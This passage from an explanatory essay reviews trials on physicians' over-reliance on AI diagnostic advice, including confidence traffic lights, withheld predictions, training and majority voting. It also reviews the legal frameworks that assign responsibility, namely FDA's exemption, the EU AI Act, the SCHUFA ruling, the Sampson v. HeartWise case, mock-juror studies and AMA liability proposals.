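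Ventura and colleagues tested several introductions to a skin-lesion system on 418 UK adults who weren't clinicians. Examples of confident and unconfident predictions made no reliable difference to how well people's trust matched the system's performance. Telling participants that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the result did have an effect, but only on their ratings of individual cases. Their trust did not become better matched to performance over 15 cases. Participants rated their trust but made no diagnoses, so the effect on decisions is unknown.

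The best test of a signal for individual cases is the June 2026 trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians trained to use LLMs diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical questions, and a numerical rating with a traffic light for each recommendation.

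Three LLMs from different companies set the colour by rating their confidence in the recommendation, according to the trial's registration. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score averages all six cases, so if the whole gain came from the three altered ones, it was about 15 points on each. That would be about half the 28-point loss per altered case implied by the earlier trial with planted errors. But the result could also combine a 20-point gain on the altered cases with a 5-point loss on the sound ones. The average alone can't show whether the cues made physicians better judges of the advice or just more suspicious of it, or which of the two cues helped.

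The traffic light may also work less well on real mistakes. The researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, and other models could probably spot many of these. When an LLM makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one and turn the light green. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. A better test would use ChatGPT's own errors and report how often each colour appeared beside them.

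### Systems that hold back an answer

Software can also withhold answers with low confidence scores. Suppose it reads 1,000 scans, gets 100 wrong and attaches a confidence score to each answer. The hospital sets a cut-off that withholds the 200 least certain answers, 60 of which are wrong. Physicians then see 800 answers, of which 40 are wrong, so the error rate among the answers they see falls from 10% to 5%. They also lose 140 correct answers. A stricter cut-off might withhold 400 answers, 80 of them wrong. The error rate would fall to about 3%, but physicians would lose 320 correct answers.

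The errors that remain are those the software makes with high confidence. Physicians may be especially likely to follow them, because software that flags uncertainty in other cases seems more believable when it flags none. No confidence cut-off would have helped the 52-year-old woman whose early cancer the Dutch software classed as certainly absent.

Withholding an answer also helps only if people outperform the software on the cases it leaves to them. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gives an encouraging but very small example from skin-cancer images. Participants classified only 53% of cases correctly overall, far fewer than the AI, but more than half of them correctly classified two of the three images the AI got wrong.

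Simulations of this approach usually assume that clinicians who get no answer will decide as they would have without any software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians, about three-quarters of them physicians and most of the others nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians read cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The AI gave a separate score for each cause, and the clinicians chose the treatments. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the predictions the system identified as potentially harmful.

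| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition whom clinicians treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition whom clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. In respiratory failure, missed treatment may well be the worse error, since a patient with pneumonia who gets no antibiotics can deteriorate quickly.

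This was also close to a best case, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The system therefore withheld every wrong prediction and few correct ones. In clinical use, software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other causes. If so, it might be safer to withhold all of a patient's scores when one is doubtful. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation task in which people saw either the AI's whole answer or none of it, and withholding the answer did reduce the harm from wrong advice. Clinicians who had used decision support before regained all their lost accuracy, while the others regained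 only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with decision support may not explain the difference.

### Training and algorithmic consultants

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt because it requires no change to the software, but the evidence for it is weak. Wrong recommendations still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, feedback on performance didn't significantly improve clinicians' results with the AI.

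Clinical skill may matter more than knowledge of AI. Xu and colleagues found that physicians who were right only when the AI was right had also been less accurate without it. This is partly an artefact of the measure, since a physician who knows little about skin disease will misdiagnose the cases the AI gets wrong even without deferring to it. Still, a general course on AI seems unlikely to help someone recognise a rash they have never learned to identify.

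A more ambitious proposal is to train specialists, sometimes called algorithmic consultants, who interpret algorithms for other clinicians. A family doctor puzzled by a cancer score could ask a consultant whether the system had used the patient's latest blood test, whether it had been accurate for similar patients at that hospital, and what cut-off triggered the flag. Few clinicians have time to learn this about every system they use, but one consultant could learn it for a whole hospital.

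This is sensible, but it seems that no trial has tested it yet. The main difficulty is knowing when to call the consultant. Clinicians who are following wrong advice are often confident, as in the autism study, and a confident clinician won't ask for help. Consultants would probably catch more errors if a fixed rule required physicians to call them, for instance whenever a physician abandons a recorded diagnosis for the software's. Consultants could also choose cut-offs and audit results, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem at the bedside.

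### Using several independent opinions

The most direct evidence of better judgement comes from combining several doctors' decisions, without changing what they see on the screen. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) covers 32 medical professionals who looked for dividing cells in tumour images with AI assistance. When the majority decision of three pathologists replaced the decision of one, acceptance of right advice rose by about 9% and rejection of wrong advice by about 31%.

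Voting helps when most people would resist the error. If three pathologists independently reject a piece of wrong advice 65% of the time each, the majority will reject it about 72% of the time. That falls to about 28% if each rejects it only 35% of the time, as Chanda's physicians did when a citation seemed to support the LLM. Voting also takes three times the labour, so a hospital would have to reserve it for high-stakes decisions.

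A simpler alternative is to have the physician and the system each give an answer without seeing the other's, then combine the two using a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent answers this way makes people and AI more accurate together. The method removes anchoring completely, but it also takes the final decision away from the physician, which many physicians would object to.

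No remedy that leaves one physician in charge has clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice while preserving acceptance of right advice. Signals about the individual case seem the most promising because they at least carry information about which answers to doubt. Step-by-step reasoning might meet both goals if its benefit held up when every format gave the same diagnoses. Citations would be safer if apparent support better indicated whether an answer is right. Withholding doubtful answers is harder to recommend where a missed treatment is the worse error.

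## Who counts as the decision-maker in law

When wrong advice leads to harm, a court may have to decide whether the physician, the hospital or the developer was at fault. Some laws that apply earlier determine whether a regulator oversees the software, and others let the person affected ask for a human to reconsider the result. These laws distinguish advice from decisions in different ways, so the same system's output can count as advice under one law and as a decision under another.

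### The US exemption for software a professional can check

In the United States the line runs through the definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of that definition, so its developers don't need FDA's permission to sell it. FDA lists four criteria, and software must meet all of them to be exempt:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
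- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a practice guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient.

The fourth criterion is the closest thing in US law to the rule that software informs and the physician decides. The statute exempts software that is *intended* to enable independent review, so FDA looks mainly at the design and labelling and does not apply the influence test described earlier. A product could meet the criterion even if most physicians accepted its advice without reviewing it.

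The first criterion concerns the type of data the software analyses and has little to do with who decides. Software that measures a nodule on a chest scan is a device, even though the radiologist can look at the same scan and disagree. FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that recommends a single antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but it would if the software also analysed spectroscopy data to identify the infection. Software that advises patients or their carers directly is always a device.

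Software can be a medical device whether or not it is autonomous. The category includes both a mammography tool that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist and a retinal screening system that gives a result without a physician.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, applied something close to the content test. A list of treatment options could qualify for the exemption, but a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease could not. FDA reasoned that such outputs direct professionals instead of supporting them.

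The 29 January 2026 version keeps that reading of the statute but softens its effect. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. For example, software may now assign a patient with chronic low back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon, provided a professional reviews the recommendation. That software is still legally a device, and because the guidance isn't binding, FDA could decide to enforce the rules without a new law.

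The change probably matters less for physicians' judgement than it seems. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when GPT-4 gave five ranked diagnoses than when it gave one. This counts against the old preference for lists, which was based on the assumption that several options leave more room to think.

Urgent decisions remain outside the exemption. FDA does not regulate a score that predicts future heart attacks from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it regulates one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It makes the same distinction between chronic back pain and back pain after an injury. In 2022 FDA treated urgency as a sign that software was directing the professional. It now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, because an urgent decision probably leaves the professional too little time for the review.

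In its guidance, FDA discusses automation bias, including errors of both commission and omission, and argues that the bias grows when there is no time to consider other information. The evidence for this last claim is mixed. Pathologists facing a countdown moved further towards the software's estimate but did not abandon correct answers more often.

A bigger problem is that ample time doesn't ensure a good review. The physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI had about 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still misled them. FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests to show that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. It could also ask for tests that include known errors.

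### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes the physician's power to intervene a legal requirement. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article links particularly to systems that give recommendations for people to act on. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

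Much diagnostic software will count as high-risk, because the category includes AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body, as well as systems that triage emergency patients. But the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

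Article 14 requires more than a signature, since a physician who lacks the training or authority to reject an output can't provide the oversight it describes. It does less to ensure that oversight works. Knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The Act has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, which doesn't apply to a cancer diagnosis. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

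### When a score is itself a decision

A European ruling on credit scores comes closest to the influence test. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends it to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

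The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score in choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was poor.

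The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank to explain the score's logic, but the bank wouldn't know it, and the agency that did would have no duty to explain it.

In the heart-valve case, suppose an outside company calculates the patient's risk and the surgeons turn down practically everyone above their cut-off. On the court's reasoning, the company's calculation could count as the decision, even though a surgeon wrote "not a candidate". The patient could then ask for a person to reconsider the case and could contest the result. The company would also need a stronger legal basis than usual, such as explicit consent, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

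This reading of the ruling faces several obstacles. The case was about contracts with banks, and refusing to operate isn't obviously the same kind of act, though its effect on the patient is at least as significant. Many hospitals run their own scores, so the party that calculates the score and the party that decides may be the same. Clinicians also often enter their own assessments into a score, such as how frail a patient looks, so the processing may not be solely automated. The patient would also need evidence of how often the surgeons depart from the score.

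The ruling is still useful for physicians. It implies that signing off on a score isn't enough to keep it an input rather than a decision, and that they have to depart from the score when the facts of a case call for it.

### California's rule for insurers

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting an algorithm deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue can decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The software can't base its output solely on data about a group of patients.

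These requirements address the main complaints in the insurance disputes. It would be hard to argue that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has considered the patient's history. A length of stay predicted only from earlier patients would also be a problem.

The law has limited reach because federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, where UnitedHealth used nH Predict, and for health plans that employers fund themselves. The act also sets no minimum review time, so regulators must use records or audits to find out whether a reviewer actually considered anything. States can also loosen their requirements, as Utah did when it waived its rules for AI prescription renewals.

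### The Alabama heart-screening case

None of these laws settles who pays when a patient is harmed. In the United States, that depends mostly on negligence law. The patient has to show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A physician breaches the duty by failing to do what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same situation.

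The Alabama case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, whose opinion FindLaw reproduces, shows how this works when software has contributed to the result. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart evaluation because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal.

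The software labelled Sampson's heart ultrasound normal, and a clinic physician read his electrocardiogram as normal. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

The same physician testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. As far as he knew, HeartWise received only the measurements, not the images. If so, the patient received a "normal" result without any physician at the clinic or the company having looked at the images.

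Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two physicians. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and in May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court partly reversed that judgment. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, explains the outcome for HeartWise by its licence, which left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence did say that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". But this was only one of several reasons why the negligence claim against the company failed:

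- Under the licence, HeartWise was responsible for entering the measurements correctly and for the accuracy of the software's rules. The widow hadn't alleged a mistake in either, and offered no evidence of one.
- Her own cardiology expert didn't criticise the programme. He said it was built for people in their fifties, and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.
- She argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but her complaint hadn't claimed that.
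- The errors she described were errors of medical care. Alabama has a separate statute for those, and she accepted that it didn't cover HeartWise.

The clause helped assign diagnosis to the physicians, but it didn't make the developer immune from liability. The court accepted that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. The licence might not have protected the company if the widow had alleged and shown that the software mislabelled an abnormal measurement.

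The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its marketing. The company told the court its product was a screening tool for doctors, but its brochure promised that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". One justice dissented on this point, finding no substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on any particular statement.

The Supreme Court also sent the negligence claims against the physicians and the clinic back to the trial court, but for a procedural reason. According to Justia's summary of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, nobody had properly put those claims before the trial court for judgment, so the Supreme Court didn't decide whether the physicians were at fault. The case is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that a contract settles who the decision-maker was.

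### What mock jurors hold against a radiologist

There are few precedents on physicians who used AI, and most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have tested invented cases on members of the public. In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two such lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether the jurors were told its error rate.

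The table gives the results for the brain bleed reported in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) and *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
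| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer.

Radiologists were clearly penalized for contradicting a correct AI system, but it is uncertain whether agreeing with a mistaken one protected them. Each group had at most about 270 people, so a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. Learning the AI's error rate made a larger difference. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic", so a reminder of its mistakes makes them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

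Error rates also help to correct for hindsight. Jurors know that the flag was right, but the radiologist had to judge it knowing only that some flags are. In the bowel cancer example, 98 of every 114 flags were false alarms. A physician who dismissed one of the other 16 may have been careless, but a juror can't judge that fairly without knowing about the 98 false alarms. A physician can use this defence only if the developer or the hospital has measured the error rate.

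A second study, published in March 2026, tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects how people judge liability. It again used the case of the brain bleed. The patient in that case received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had seen no bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked once, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked twice.

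The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, so looking twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. However, the two figures come from different samples, and the second study didn't test what happens when the AI misses the bleed.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and may see a single look as passive deference to the machine. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second is odd because the radiologist who looked once had overruled the machine. Jurors may simply have thought that someone who contradicts a warning should have taken more care.

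Reading the scan before seeing the output is legally safer and, unusually, also what designers recommend. Looking twice helped the radiologist's defence, but the patient in the story suffered the same injury either way, so the story does not show whether looking twice would find more bleeds.

### Advice that matches standard care

The radiologists in these cases had missed something, whereas another set of experiments looked at choosing a treatment. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen suggested that malpractice law might discourage physicians from following AI advice that departs from standard care, because courts tend to favour physicians who follow customary practice.

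Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this idea on 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not on juries. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose health deteriorated after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same choice.

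These are the averages for the US adults, arranged by the dose the patient received:

| | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised a physician's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whether or not the AI agreed. Physicians who gave the standard dose with the AI's support received the highest ratings, and those who gave a nonstandard dose without it received the lowest. When the AI recommends a nonstandard dose, the physician has to choose between following the recommendation and giving the standard dose, and the ratings for these two choices were about the same.

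German physicians also rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 versus 6.03), so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on having a lay jury. The physicians were more lenient overall, though, and rated following the AI's advice as equally reasonable whether the dose it recommended was standard or nonstandard.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not be a barrier to using AI. That seems right, but the evidence is limited. All the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, the differences were under a point, and the study covers only one scenario about one drug dose. Mock jurors also don't hear opposing experts or deliberate together before reaching a verdict.

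### The incentive to follow a flag

The jury results suggest that liability pushes physicians toward following the software. Suppose it flags 100 brain scans that a radiologist considers clear, and five of them do show a bleed. If the radiologist overrules all 100 flags and all five patients sue, the radiologist would lose between three and four cases, based on the 73% figure. Without any AI, the radiologist would lose about three cases over the same five misses. If the radiologist instead orders a second scan for everyone, no patient can sue over a missed bleed, but 95 people have a scan they didn't need.

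For a brain bleed, 95 extra scans may well be worth it. But the legal incentive to order them barely changes when the flags become less accurate. If only one in 1,000 of the doubtful flags were right, ordering the scan would still be legally safer for the radiologist, although by the threshold formula it might no longer be good for the patients. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both jury studies, told Penn State that radiologists have reason not to contradict AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, which everyone pays for.

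An all-clear from the software puts much less pressure on a radiologist to agree than a warning does. Jurors were hardly more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a bleed when the AI had missed it too, so a radiologist who sees something suspicious has no strong legal reason to ignore it. The earlier calculation with invented units of blame did not show this difference because it assumed the same penalties for every kind of advice. Fear of a lawsuit probably makes radiologists over-rely on warnings more than on all-clears.

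People also tend to blame the person nearest the patient, as the idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. Bettelheim quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently regard physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to the belief that the human operator controls the technology.

### What the American Medical Association wants

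The AMA responded on 29 October 2026 with a framework that gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. The framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Under such a clause, a customer typically promises to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, so a hospital may end up paying for a fault in software it can't inspect.

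Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA adopted a policy calling for new state and federal laws. These would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product, that organisation or the vendor should be responsible for the resulting errors. The AMA gives the example of a system that makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, when the physician may have no way to check what data it used.

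The disclosure rule seems the most useful, because error rates help physicians decide which flags to doubt and help jurors judge those decisions afterwards. The rule about required products is also fair, because someone who can't decline a tool has less control over its mistakes.

The liability shield is harder to assess, because it depends on what "as intended" means. Under FDA's fourth criterion, the intended use of exempt software includes independent review by the professional. A physician who signs forty drafts unread isn't using the software as intended, and presumably wouldn't qualify for the shield. But a developer could write on the label that the physician must verify every output. Almost any harmful error would then show that the physician had failed to verify something, and the shield would protect almost nobody. If "as intended" is read broadly, physicians who can't be sued for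 following advice have less reason to check it.

The proposals are also slightly inconsistent with the AMA's other message that month, which clearly distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine and reserved the latter for physicians. Physicians who insist on making the decision can reasonably ask not to be held responsible for defects they couldn't have found, but protection from errors that a careful review would have caught is harder to justify.

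Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, according to Bettelheim, because flaws in a black box are hard for anyone else to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group would leave more of the work to others, but neither can monitor the systems well alone, because hospitals hold the records that show how often their physicians follow wrong advice and developers know best how their software fails.
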